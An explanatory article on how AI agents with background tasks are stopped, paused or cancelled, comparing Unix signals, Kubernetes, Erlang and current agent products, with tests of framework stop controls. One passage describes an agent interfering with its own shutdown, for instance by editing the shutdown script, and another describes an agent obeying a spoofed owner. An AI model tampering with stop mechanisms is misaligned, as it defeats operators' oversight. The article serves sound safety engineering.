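# Shutdown and interruptibility in AI systems that run background tasks

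## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that has work in the background?

Shutting down an AI system means ending its activity on the order of someone entitled to give it. This is simple for a chatbot that only writes text, because nothing else is running. It is harder for AI agents, which edit files, run commands and call other services over many steps with little supervision. The language model in an agent only produces text. A program around it, which developers call the harness, reads that text, carries out the actions it requests, sends back the results and repeats the cycle until the work is complete. The stop button is part of the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) also lists the permission checks, the stored conversation and the software that starts and stops the agent among its parts.

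AI agents now do much of their work in background tasks, which run without holding up the conversation or process that started them. Such a task might be a long build, a test run or a check that repeats every hour. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a screen that lists all of a user's sessions, including those that run with no terminal attached. A developer can start a bug fix, a code review and a hunt for an unreliable test, then close the window while they run. If the developer later decides to stop "the agent", it is not obvious which of this work should stop.

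### What a stop can act on

A stop can apply to at least seven things. They are roughly nested, from the sentence the model is generating to work on machines the operator does not own.

| Layer | What it is | What may carry on if only this layer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Current reply | The text or tool request the model is producing now | Commands already under way; the session itself |
| Session | One conversation, with its history and task list | Background commands, scheduled jobs |
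| Harness process | The running program that hosts the session | Processes that have detached from it; jobs that a separate scheduler holds |
| Child processes | Ordinary programs the harness started, such as a compiler or a server | The model, which may start the same command again |
| Sub-agents | Agents that another agent started to do part of its work | The parent agent; commands the sub-agents launched |
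| Scheduled jobs | Entries that start work at set times or intervals | A run that has already begun |
| Outside services | Work handed to systems that someone else operates | Everything local; effects already produced |

Current products divide their controls in the same way. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a manual page for Claude Code, lists separate keyboard shortcuts for interrupting the reply, killing the background sub-agents and exiting the session.

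Users sometimes want background work to keep running. Detaching from a background session in Claude Code leaves the session running, and Anthropic documents this as the purpose of the feature. Joshi likewise accepts a stop that spares background work as a legitimate design, provided that the model is told about it. The problem arises when the operator believes that more has stopped than actually has. Joshi found a clear case of this in his own harness. In a mode that handles a single request and then exits, he pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as aborted, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. About 30 seconds later, the process exited with the code that conventionally signals success. All three trials had the same result.

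That result comes from one harness, tested by the person who built it, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined six agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, and confirmed on current releases that a tool can still take effect after the caller has seen the run cancelled. This happens on the standard path, where the tool runs in a separate worker thread, because a program can stop waiting for a thread without ending it. A task that is still running after the session or agent that started it has ended is called an orphaned task.

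Operators have the least control at the outermost layer, where agents pass tasks to one another, often across company boundaries, through protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A). *Airlock* (2026), which compares frameworks, reports that an operator using A2A can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all, and that the receiving side attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, describes a similar limit on authority. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system. A halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and Perez holds that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

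### Pausing, cancelling and shutting down

Stopping an agent can mean pausing it, which suspends it so that it can resume from the same place. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines pausing as a process in which the runtime saves the state of execution, issues a token for resuming, and holds the agent until a stated condition comes true or an optional time limit runs out. If a designer sets a time limit, the paused agent starts again when the limit expires, whether or not anybody has looked at the problem.

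Cancelling stops one piece of work, such as a command or a delegated task, while the rest of the system keeps running. A graceful shutdown ends the whole system but first lets running work reach an orderly state. A forced stop ends the work immediately, whatever its state. Designers often combine the two with a grace period, the longest time a graceful shutdown may take before a forced stop. Perez cites an industrial machinery standard that makes a similar distinction between cutting power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop.

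The reason for having both is that stopping some work at the wrong moment does damage. A safe point is a moment in a job when someone can halt it without leaving damage or a half-made change. Even abrupt controls tend to wait for a safe point that is very near. GitHub describes Ctrl+C in its Copilot command-line agent as a "hard stop", but a file write already in progress still completes, so that the file is not corrupted, and only the remaining planned changes are cancelled. That delay is too short to object to, but waiting becomes contentious when the next safe point is minutes or hours away, or when nobody knows where it is. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it "to a halt in a safe state", but as Perez complains, it does not settle what counts as safe or who may give the order.

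None of these commands undoes what the agent has already done. A sent email stays sent, and a deleted table stays deleted until someone restores it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists reversing an agent's actions alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping it, and makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reverting their effects. That party may not be the one who can stop the agent.

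### Work that ends and work that does not

Graceful shutdown assumes that running work will eventually reach an orderly state, but whether it does depends on the kind of work. Docker makes this distinction in *Background Jobs Tool*, the manual for a feature that lets an agent start shell commands and continue with something else. An agent can ask for a message when a build or a test suite finishes, but Docker advises against asking for one from servers and file watchers, which are "expected to run until stopped".

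An indefinite job is a background task with no completion condition. Length has nothing to do with it. A build that takes twelve hours is finite, because there is a state of affairs that counts as the build being complete, and a monitor that started ten seconds ago is indefinite, because there is none. (A finite task can still hang, of course, and then the person waiting for it cannot easily tell the difference.)

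Unix programmers have long called a lasting background process a daemon, and the word is now used for AI systems too. *Introducing Daemons*, by Charlie Labs, a company that sells coding agents, presents daemons as a new category of product meant to look after what other agents leave behind. *AI Daemons* (Phoenix, 2026), which summarises an account by Riley Tomasek, contrasts the two most fully. An ordinary agent completes a task that a person gives it, such as fixing a bug, and is done when the fix ships. A daemon fills a role, such as keeping proposed code changes ready to merge. It responds to events in its environment without a human prompt, and Phoenix describes its work as never done. Phoenix also counts it as a success that people eventually forget the daemon is running. This is a drawback for anyone who has to stop the system, because an operator cannot name a job to cancel if nobody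 remembers it.

The contrast is a little sharper in these sources, which are promotional or enthusiastic, than in the products. One of Charlie Labs' example daemons labels new issues in a project's issue tracker. It runs whenever an issue arrives, and once a day it processes up to 20 issues that it missed. Each activation is short and bounded, although the role continues indefinitely. Many indefinite jobs are similarly made up of finite tasks, and the gaps between those tasks are natural safe points for shutdown.

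An instruction to "let running work finish" is ambiguous when a job has no set end. It could mean finishing the current piece of work, which is a short wait, or finishing the whole role, which never ends, so a job with no urgency could keep the whole system up. Developers can easily build the second reading into software without intending to. In Claude Code, a supervisor program shuts down the process of a session that has finished its work and sat unattended for about an hour. Anthropic explains that a session with a pending scheduled task counts as still working, so its process stays. This rule covers only the cleanup of idle sessions, and a user's explicit stop command still ends the session, but it shows how a job with nothing to do at present can keep a process running.

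### Two senses of interruptibility

A system is interruptible if authorised people can halt it at any time, within a known delay and without its interference. Writers on the subject use "interruptibility" for two things, and a system can have one without the other.

One is a property of the machinery, which must end its running processes and start no new action once the shutdown order comes. Engineers can test this without an AI model. *Stop Means Stop* does so with small programs that exercise only the framework's own controls. Joshi's command that kept running after it was cancelled was a failure of this kind, and the model played no part in it.

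The other is whether the model is disposed to let the stop work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests, starts from the requirement that agents stop when an authorised operator tells them to. An older, narrower version of this requirement comes from machine learning, where a system trained by reward may come to treat interruptions as bad outcomes and avoid them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, credits Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong with the groundbreaking work on this problem, and states the rule that an interrupted agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". He also notes that the rule applies only after an actual interruption, so it does not cover a system that foresees one.

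How much the model's disposition matters depends on how the shutdown order is delivered. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested an agent that was partway through a routine server check when a halt notice appeared, either in the output of its own command or as a message in the conversation. The agent counted as having stopped only if it issued no further commands. Such a notice is text for the model to read, so it works only if the model's next output complies. Killing the process does not require the model's compliance. Perez stresses that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it, and that this program is conventional software, which an operator can stop by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

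I̶t would be too quick to conclude that good machinery makes the disposition irrelevant.

A harness with broad permissions executes whatever commands the model issues, and some of those commands can interfere with the stop mechanism, for instance by editing the script that performs the shutdown. Perez therefore wants the stop to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The Singapore Consensus also asks that the agent be unable to tamper with these mechanisms, which is a stronger demand than asking it not to tamper with them.

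An agent can also be too ready to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The definition includes the word "authorised" because of cases like this.

### Four jobs and a stop button

Consider an agent that maintains a company's software. One evening it has four jobs in the background.

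- Job A is a test run with 12 minutes left. If someone cuts it short, the agent can start it again later, and the only loss is the time.
- Job B is a database migration, a change to the way the company's data is organised. It is 90 seconds from its commit, the moment at which the change becomes permanent as a whole. Cutting it before then is costly, because someone has to clear up the partial change and repeat the work.
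- Job C is a memory-consolidation loop. The agent goes back over its notes from earlier work, merges duplicates and discards what is out of date. There are always more notes, so the loop has no end, but it reaches a safe point every 30 seconds.
- Job D is a nightly update of the outside code libraries on which the company's software depends. A schedule starts it, and it starts a sub-agent to do the work. Ending the sub-agent leaves the schedule in place, and deleting the schedule leaves a running sub-agent untouched.

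When the operator presses stop, the agent may have done something alarming, or the operator may only want to restart the machine. Joshi notes that a bare keystroke carries no reason with it, so the harness receives the same signal in either case. If the rule is to let running work finish, the operator will wait 90 seconds for the migration, 12 minutes for the tests and forever for the memory loop. Ending everything at once would wreck the migration to save 90 seconds. Should the harness stop the tests but let the migration finish? If the memory loop may run to its next safe point, what prevents it from continuing to the one after that? Does the order also apply to scheduled work, or will a new sub-agent start tonight on a system that the operator believes is off?

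## How do ordinary software and machines decide what may delay a stop?

Programmers had to decide what may delay a stop long before AI agents existed, because people also stop ordinary programs mid-task. Their rules differ in how long a job may delay the stop and who sets that limit. These rules apply directly to AI agents, since a harness and the programs it starts are ordinary software.

### A request, then a kill

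On Unix-like systems, one program stops another by sending it a signal, a short message that the operating system delivers. The usual one is SIGTERM. It ends the process by default, but according to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, the program can instead ignore the signal or catch it by running a function that its author wrote. That function might finish writing a file and close a connection before exiting. Another signal, SIGKILL, also ends the process, but no process can catch, block or ignore it. The process therefore has no chance to clean up and may leave a change unfinished.

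SIGTERM relies on the program to find a safe point to stop, which is reasonable because usually only the program's own code can identify one. SIGKILL is for programs that never reach a safe point. The signals do not specify how long to wait before sending SIGKILL, and at a terminal the person waiting decides.

A signal can go to one process, a group of processes or every process on the machine, so killing only a parent process does not kill the processes it started. Those processes also inherit some of the parent's settings. If a harness is ignoring SIGTERM when it starts a build, the build will ignore SIGTERM too, unless its own code changes the setting.

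Service managers limit how long a service can delay a stop. On most Linux systems, the service manager is systemd. To stop a service, it sends SIGTERM, waits for a timeout that is normally 90 seconds, and then sends SIGKILL. By default, it signals every process that belongs to the service, including child processes. An administrator can change or remove the timeout for each service.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large numbers of machines, has a more elaborate version. Its unit is the pod, a group of containers (isolated programs) that start and stop together. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes the sequence:

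1. Someone deletes the pod. Kubernetes records a deadline, 30 seconds away by default, after which it may kill whatever remains.
2. A supervising program on the pod's machine, the kubelet, runs any preparatory command that the pod's author has defined. It then sends SIGTERM to the main process in each container.
3. Meanwhile, Kubernetes stops routing ordinary traffic to the pod.
4. At the deadline, the kubelet has SIGKILL sent to every process still running. If the preparatory command is itself still running, it gets a single extension of 2 seconds.

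According to the documentation, the aim is to "ensure that deletes eventually complete". The pod's author can configure a longer grace period as the default, but the person deleting the pod can override it with any number, including zero.

Kubernetes also has a rule for sidecars, which are helper containers that run for as long as the pod does, such as one that monitors the main program's health. Sidecars receive SIGTERM only after the last main container has ended, so they remain available to the containers that depend on them. Although a sidecar has no completion condition, it does not keep the pod running.

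The wait can last longer than 30 seconds, because the countdown starts again from the full period if the kubelet restarts during it. When an operator forces a deletion, Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the processes have ended. The program can then still be running after the pod has disappeared from the operator's list, much as Joshi's harness recorded a command as aborted while it kept running.

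### Work that keeps a program alive

A program can also end without being told to, because it has nothing left to do. The runtime, the software that executes the program, needs a rule for which unfinished work keeps the program running. Java and Microsoft's .NET both do this by labelling threads, the separate lines of execution inside one program.

Java divides threads into daemon and non-daemon threads. According to OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, shutdown begins when the number of live non-daemon threads first drops to zero. .NET has the same division under other names. Microsoft's *Foreground and background threads* explains that a foreground thread keeps the process running and a background thread does not. (Java's choice of word is unfortunate, because a Unix daemon is a process that is meant to last.)

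The runtime does not let the exempt threads finish. In the example in Microsoft's *Thread.IsBackground Property*, a foreground thread has 10 numbers to print and a background thread has 50, and both count at the same speed. The process ends when the foreground thread finishes, which stops the background thread without warning after it has printed 12 numbers. Java stops threads just as abruptly. Programmers put cleanup that must always happen in a "finally" clause, but Christian (2022), in *Clarify that cleanup code can be skipped when the JVM terminates*, explains that these clauses do not run once the Java virtual machine (JVM), Java's runtime, terminates.

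Microsoft advises programmers to mark any thread that monitors something, such as a network connection, as a background thread, so that it does not prevent the process from ending. In effect, this means that an indefinite job such as monitoring should not keep a program running.

These labels matter most when nobody has ordered a stop. In Java, a non-daemon thread can keep an otherwise finished program running, but it can't delay an explicit call to exit, which starts the same shutdown sequence however many non-daemon threads are alive. Claude Code's rule for sessions with a pending scheduled task works the same way.

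Much of this was established practice before Java's specification described it clearly. *Define and specify Runtime shutdown sequence* (Marks, 2022) added a full description of the sequence in October 2022. The accompanying OpenJDK proposal of the same name required no change in OpenJDK's behavior, because the new text described what OpenJDK had long done.

### Clojure programs that would not exit

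A programmer who does not know the rule can write a Clojure program that finishes all its work but still cannot exit. Clojure is a programming language that runs on the JVM, and it has a feature called agents, which is unrelated to AI. A Clojure agent holds a value, and the program sends it updates that run on a shared pool of threads. These threads are non-daemon, and each one stays alive for 60 seconds after its last task in case more work arrives, which keeps the program from exiting.

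Volkmann (2009), in *terminating an app that uses agents*, asked the Clojure mailing list why a short program printed the correct answer and then hung. Someone replied that he needed to remember to call a function named shutdown-agents. Another reader tried this in an interactive session, then created a new agent and sent it work. The thread pool rejected the work and the new agent's value never changed, because the function closes the pool for every agent until the program ends. Programmers therefore had to know that the function existed and that they should call it only at the very end.

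In June 2009, Chas Emerick filed a ticket about the problem (Clojure, 2009). One of his builds had taken about 15 seconds. After he added a couple of calls to pmap, which applies an operation to many items in parallel, it took about 75 seconds, and the processor was almost idle for the extra minute. He had not knowingly used agents, but pmap uses the same thread pool internally. A later summary of the ticket reduces the fault to two one-line programs. One prints the number 1 and exits quickly, while the other computes the number in the background, prints it and then waits 60 seconds before exiting.

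The ticket collected four proposals:

- Clojure could call the shutdown function automatically when the main program ends, with a setting that lets experts turn this off. Emerick acknowledged that this would not help programs that start Clojure by another route, such as Java applications with Clojure embedded in them.
- It could make the pool's threads daemon threads. That removes the pause, but the program may then exit before background work is complete. One commenter suggested adding a hook, a piece of code that runs at shutdown, to close the pool and wait for work already under way.
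- It could discourage use of the shutdown function and require programmers to wait explicitly for any result they need.
- It could keep idle threads for much less than 60 seconds. Emerick floated 1 or 5, but could not tell what the extra creation and destruction of threads would do to performance.

In the summer of 2014, five years after the report, a contributor wrote patches for the first two and noted that Clojure should adopt at most one of them. He had also added warnings to the examples on a community documentation site. Those warnings help programmers who read them, but either patch would also have affected programmers who had never heard of the problem.

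The runtime mistakenly treats live threads as a sign of unfinished work, so Emerick's build waited a minute for threads that had nothing to do. In .NET, pool threads are background threads by default, which avoids the pause but means a program can exit while its pool is still busy.

Drew, another Clojure user, had scheduled scripts whose exit function called shutdown-agents and then asked the JVM to exit, but the processes kept running for weeks until he killed them by hand. When he ran the same code without agents, the JVM exited normally. The pool's 60-second timeout cannot explain a delay of weeks, and other users' explanations did not settle the cause. Drew suspected that few people had noticed the problem because most Java programs are meant to stay running.

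### A separate limit for each job

The programming language Erlang lets the programmer decide how long each process may delay a stop. Its standard libraries, called OTP, organise a program as a tree in which supervisor processes start, watch and stop the processes below them. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes three shutdown settings for these child processes. The first kills the child immediately. The second tells it to shut down, waits up to a set time and then kills it if it is still running. The third tells it to shut down and waits for as long as it takes. The default wait is 5 seconds for ordinary worker processes and unlimited for supervisors.

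Even when the wait is unlimited, the supervisor has already told the child to stop and is waiting for it to clean up and exit, not to finish its job. The manual warns against using this setting carelessly for a worker, because the shutdown of the whole tree then depends on that one process, whose cleanup "must always return".

Supervisors have unlimited time to shut down by default because they must stop their own children before exiting. If a supervisor's parent kills it partway through, it may have already cut its links to children it hasn't terminated, and they keep running with no supervisor. Similarly, if an AI agent has started sub-agents, a deadline that gives it plenty of time to stop itself may be too short for it to stop everything beneath it, leaving orphaned tasks.

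Sidequest's *Graceful Shutdown*, the manual for a JavaScript job queue, describes a more generous policy that lets running jobs finish. On the first SIGTERM, the queue takes no new jobs and waits for the current ones, with no overall time limit. A second signal ends everything at once, but somebody has to be there to send it. The manual treats a job that never ends as a bug, advising developers whose shutdown hangs to check their jobs for infinite loops. Jobs interrupted by a forced stop may run again, because Sidequest periodically looks for jobs that have been marked as running for too long and retries them.

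### Locks that delay or block

In all of these systems, the rule for waiting is fixed before the stop arrives. Linux also lets a program hold off a shutdown at run time. systemd's *Inhibitor Locks* describes how a program takes a lock against shutdown, giving its name and its reason. The lock has two main modes.

A delay lock postpones the shutdown until the program releases it or a time limit passes. The documentation shows a limit of 5 seconds. Delay locks are meant for programs such as a word processor that needs a moment to save a document. A block lock has no time limit. While a program holds one, an ordinary user's request to shut down fails, and only someone with sufficient privileges can override the lock. The documentation's examples are burning a CD and upgrading the system's software, both finite jobs that an interruption can ruin.

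Several safeguards limit abuse. Taking a lock requires permission, and systemd's developers expect delay locks to be easier to obtain than block locks because delay locks do less harm. Anyone investigating a refused shutdown can list the current locks with their owners and reasons. If the program holding a lock crashes, the operating system releases the lock automatically, but a program that hangs without crashing, or whose work never ends, keeps its lock. Recent versions of systemd add a weaker block lock, which has no effect on requests from the system administrator or the user who owns the lock.

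Locks can also clash with grace periods at other layers, because an inner grace period is guaranteed in full only if the layers outside it wait at least as long. A post on a forum for Rancher, a company that sells Kubernetes tools, lists a delay lock held by the kubelet on a machine configured to limit such delays to 5 seconds. The kubelet normally gives each pod 30 seconds, so if the limit applied, the machine would go down 25 seconds before the pods' time was up. The post, *InhibitDelayMaxSec is not honoured in SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4*, complains that the limit did not apply.

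### Stop categories for machines

Engineers who build machinery face the same trade-off, and for them a bad stop can injure someone. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. The machine then coasts, or its brakes engage, without further control.
- Category 1 uses the machine's power to bring it to a controlled stop and cuts the power afterwards.
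- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, so that a motor can, for instance, hold a raised load in position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on an assessment of the machine's risks. For a heavy spinning part, powered braking can be safer than letting it coast to a stop. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the power on, so the machine could move again. Releasing the emergency-stop button must only permit someone to restart the machine, not restart it automatically.

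Category 0 resembles SIGKILL, category 1 a graceful shutdown and category 2 a pause. But the controlled stop in category 1 is narrower than a graceful shutdown in Sidequest. A lathe under a category 1 stop slows its spindle but does not finish the part it is cutting. The delay is for reaching a safe state, which a machine can do even if its work has no end.

### The four jobs under each rule

These rules give different results for the agent with four background jobs: a test run with 12 minutes left (A), a database migration 90 seconds from its commit (B), an endless memory loop with a safe point every 30 seconds (C) and a nightly update that has not started (D). If the jobs run side by side, the delay is the longest time any of them still needs, or the grace period if that is shorter.

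| Rule | Delay | What happens to jobs A, B and C | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everything at once | None | All three end immediately, B with 90 seconds to go | Any job can recover from being cut off anywhere |
| Wait for every job | Endless | A and B finish; C never does | Every job has an end |
| Wait for every job except C | 12 minutes | A and B finish; C ends wherever it happens to be | Someone has labelled the jobs correctly, and exempt work is safe to lose |
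| Allow 30 seconds for everything | 30 seconds | A is lost; B dies 60 seconds before its commit; C can stop at a safe point | All jobs can reach a safe point in the same short time |
| Set a limit for each job | 90 seconds | A ends at once; B commits; C stops at a safe point | Someone knows how long each job needs |

Exempting C prevents the endless wait, but the operator still waits 12 minutes for a test run that the agent could simply repeat. The exemption means only that nobody waits for C, and it doesn't signal C to stop. C therefore passes about 24 safe points in those 12 minutes, and the runtime may then cut it off between safe points.

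The 30-second grace period fails for a different reason. It suits C but is far too short for B. Raising it to 90 seconds leaves no margin if the database is slow, so a careful operator might choose two minutes. The longer limit does little harm when every job responds to SIGTERM, because A can quit immediately and the system shuts down as soon as B commits. But if A ignores the signal, the operator waits the full two minutes, even though A would not finish in that time.

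Separate limits give the best result here. In Erlang, the programmer would have the supervisor kill A immediately, allow B two minutes and allow C slightly more than 30 seconds. An Erlang supervisor stops its children one at a time, in reverse start order, so the delay could reach two minutes, with 90 seconds for B and up to 30 for C. But the programmer has to know these figures in advance, because with the 5-second default the supervisor would kill B 85 seconds before its commit.

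A block lock could protect B even if nobody had predicted the 90 seconds, as long as B released it after the commit. A delay lock with a 5-second limit would not be enough. If C took a block lock, every ordinary shutdown request would fail until someone with the right privileges overrode the lock. The software may allow a job like C to do this even if the job should never have that power.

Job D is not in the table because it has no running process to signal or wait for. It can still start work tonight if its schedule belongs to a program outside the one that the operator stopped. Erlang's manual shows how to handle this kind of job. By default, a supervisor restarts any child that ends, so the programmer has to stop the child through the supervisor and then delete the entry that describes it. The entry returns if the supervisor itself restarts and the entry was part of its original configuration.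 For job D, the operator would likewise have to disable the schedule first and then check for a sub-agent that had already started. If the operator checked first, the schedule could start another sub-agent before it was disabled.

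## What happens to background work when users stop today's AI agents?

AI agent products use a mix of the stopping rules found in ordinary software. In some products, ending the session stops everything it started, while in others background work continues until the user gives a separate command to stop it. A user who wants to stop everything therefore has to know which command stops which work.

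### Which command stops which work

Exiting an ordinary Claude Code session, which runs in the user's terminal, ends its background commands, but leaving a background session does not stop it. A user can open a background session in a terminal, but according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, typing /exit or pressing Ctrl+C twice only detaches from the session, which continues until the user types /stop.

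If a user tries to leave an ordinary session that still has background work, Claude Code shows a dialog instead of quitting. One option is to move the session to the background and exit. The user learns from the dialog that something is still running, but a user who chooses that option will have a background session to stop later.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run shell commands in background terminals while it works on something else. Pressing Ctrl+C or Esc used to end the agent's current turn and close those terminals. In March 2026, according to *Agent IDE*, a public copy of Codex's source code, this was changed so that the keys ended only the turn, and users needed a separate /stop command to close the terminals. *Background Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide published later that month, also lists the terminals as surviving an interruption, and describes the feature as experimental.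 Someone used to the old behavior could press Ctrl+C and leave a server running. The new command is also a blunt one, which *Stop background terminal by#1*, a proposed change to another copy of Codex, describes as terminating all running background terminals.

Docker's agent follows a simpler rule and ends every background job when the session ends. Stopping a single job also ends its child processes. The agent can wait for a job to finish, but the time limit on that wait, 60 seconds by default, is easy to misread. When it runs out, the agent stops waiting and the job continues.

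Scheduled work also requires the program that holds the schedule to be running. OpenAI's *Automations*, for example, explains that a recurring Codex task tied to a project needs the Codex app to be open.

The table shows the behaviour documented on each date.

| What the user does | What stops | What carries on or comes back | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: press Esc | The current reply or tool call | Background sub-agents, which have their own kill shortcut | Anthropic, 30 May 2026 |
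| Claude Code: exit an ordinary session | Background commands | The whole session, if the user moves it to the background | Anthropic, 30 May 2026; Anthropic, 21 September 2026 |
| Claude Code: close the terminal on a background session | Nothing | The session | Anthropic, 21 September 2026 |
| Claude Code: type /stop in a background session | That session | Other sessions | Anthropic, 21 September 2026 |
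| Claude Code: end a session that has a repeating task | The repeating task | The task returns if the user resumes the session before it expires | Anthropic, 25 May 2026 |
| Claude Code: switch off the computer | Running sessions and local scheduled tasks | Scheduled tasks in the cloud | Anthropic, 21 September 2026; Anthropic, 2026 |
| Docker's agent: end the session | All background jobs | None of the jobs | Docker, 29 July 2026 |
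| Docker's agent: cancel one job | That job and its child processes | Other jobs | Docker, 29 July 2026 |
| Codex: press Ctrl+C or Esc | The current turn | Background terminals | *Agent IDE*, March 2026 |
| Codex: close the app | A project's scheduled tasks | None until the app runs again | OpenAI, 26 May 2026 |

Docker's rule leaves the fewest orphaned tasks, but if the user closes the session in the eleventh hour of a twelve-hour build, the build ends too. Claude Code's background sessions keep the build running, but the user has to remember a second command. Both rules depend only on where the work runs, so they treat a build, which finishes on its own, the same as a file watcher, which doesn't.

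### Stopped work that starts again

Stopping a Claude Code session does not delete it, and its state stays on disk. If the session's process has exited, Claude Code restarts it from where it left off when the user replies or reopens the session. If a laptop goes to sleep, the sessions' processes resume when it wakes.

Typing "stop" as a reply in a session is also different from using the stop command. If Claude Code cannot deliver a reply, it saves the text and sends it as the session's next prompt when the process restarts, so the model may not read "stop" until much later. The stop key, Ctrl+X, acts on the process and does not need the model to read anything. Pressing it again within two seconds deletes the session, which ends the process even if the first attempt to stop it failed.

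The list of sessions leaves out sub-agents, so an operator who checks it can't see everything a session has started. Moving a session to the background can also restart its sub-agents. Claude Code normally waits for sub-agents running in the foreground, but if the user presses the key again to skip the wait, they start over. A sub-agent that has already changed something outside the session might then repeat the change.

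For scheduled work, the right way to stop it depends on who holds the schedule. Claude Code has three arrangements:

- The /loop command repeats a task inside one session. While a self-paced loop waits for its next run, pressing Esc cancels it. Pressing Ctrl+C twice in an opened background session leaves it running, as Anthropic documents for version 2.1.295 onwards.
- A desktop task runs on the user's machine, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake.
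- A cloud task runs on servers managed by Anthropic by default, so it can start while the user's computer is off. The owner of an organisation's account can turn off the feature for all its members, which Anthropic says stops existing tasks from running.

If Job D, the nightly library update, is set up as a desktop task, it will not run if the developer closes the app before going home, but as a cloud task it will run even if the developer closes every program. A person could easily expect the reverse in each case, because the product calls both "scheduled tasks".

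According to rickhigh's *The Two Claude Code Schedulers That Run on Your Machine*, a recurring loop fires one last time and then deletes itself seven days after its creation. This works as a rough lease, because someone has to recreate the loop to keep it going. Seven days is still a long time to leave a harmful job running, so the expiry helps with forgotten loops but does little in an emergency.

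### How many agents document a way to stop?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and systems that automate office work. It reports documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had no documented stop option even though they could act autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six are in neither group in the published finding.

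Some of the controls that Staufer and colleagues found were coarse. Business platforms sometimes let operators only stop every agent or withdraw the deployed agent altogether. An operator may hesitate to stop one runaway task if doing so interrupts every other task. Users of the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet could not easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the work.

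These counts describe what companies published by 31 December 2025. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers used public information and did no experimental testing, although they opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. HubSpot Breeze may therefore have a stop button that its public documents do not mention, and any of the 20 agents with a documented stop may have one that does not work.

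### Stop controls that let work through

*Stop Means Stop*, which the independent researcher Sajjad Khan published in July 2026, tests whether documented controls work. It covers three of them: approval gates, which pause an agent until a person accepts or rejects an action; cancellation; and timeouts. Khan argues that the names and manuals of these controls lead operators to expect four things:

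- While the agent waits for a decision, none of the actions under control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the agent resumes, it does not repeat an action that it has already taken.
- Once the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action "takes effect" here when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. Khan's test programs made a log entry at that moment. He also defined failure beforehand, so each test had a yes-or-no answer.

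He tested the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met all the expectations that applied to it.

| Framework | Action takes effect during an approval pause | Action happens twice after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
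| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before an action | Not tested | Yes | The error arrives late, after the action |

In the Python frameworks, the cancellation failures were the orphaned tasks in worker threads described earlier. Three of these frameworks cleanly cancelled the same kind of tool when it ran as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt at regular points. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running after cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its standard object for work in progress. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on a programming detail that the operator never sees.

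For job B, the database migration, this could do real damage. Suppose the migration runs in a worker thread and the operator cancels it. The screen shows that the run has ended, so the operator starts the migration again while the first one is still running and has yet to commit.

In a similar fault, called a timeout "zombie", the program reports that a tool has exceeded its time limit, but the tool's action still takes effect afterwards. Three frameworks allowed this, though Khan had to impose the limit from outside for two of them, LangGraph in Python and Microsoft Agent Framework, because neither had its own run timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still happened. OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem because it does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns about the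 limitation while building the agent, before an operator depends on it.

Some frameworks can cause double execution when they resume a paused run. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so if the step charged a customer's card before asking for approval, resuming it charges the card again. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and did not repeat it in the tests. LangGraph's documentation describes its behaviour, so a careful developer can put the charge after the approval request.

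The approval failure occurs only when an agent asks a person to approve one action and starts another in the same step. All five implementations with an approval gate paused the first action and let the second go ahead, so rejecting the first could not prevent the second. Reacting faster would not help. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived during the step that raised the pause, 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

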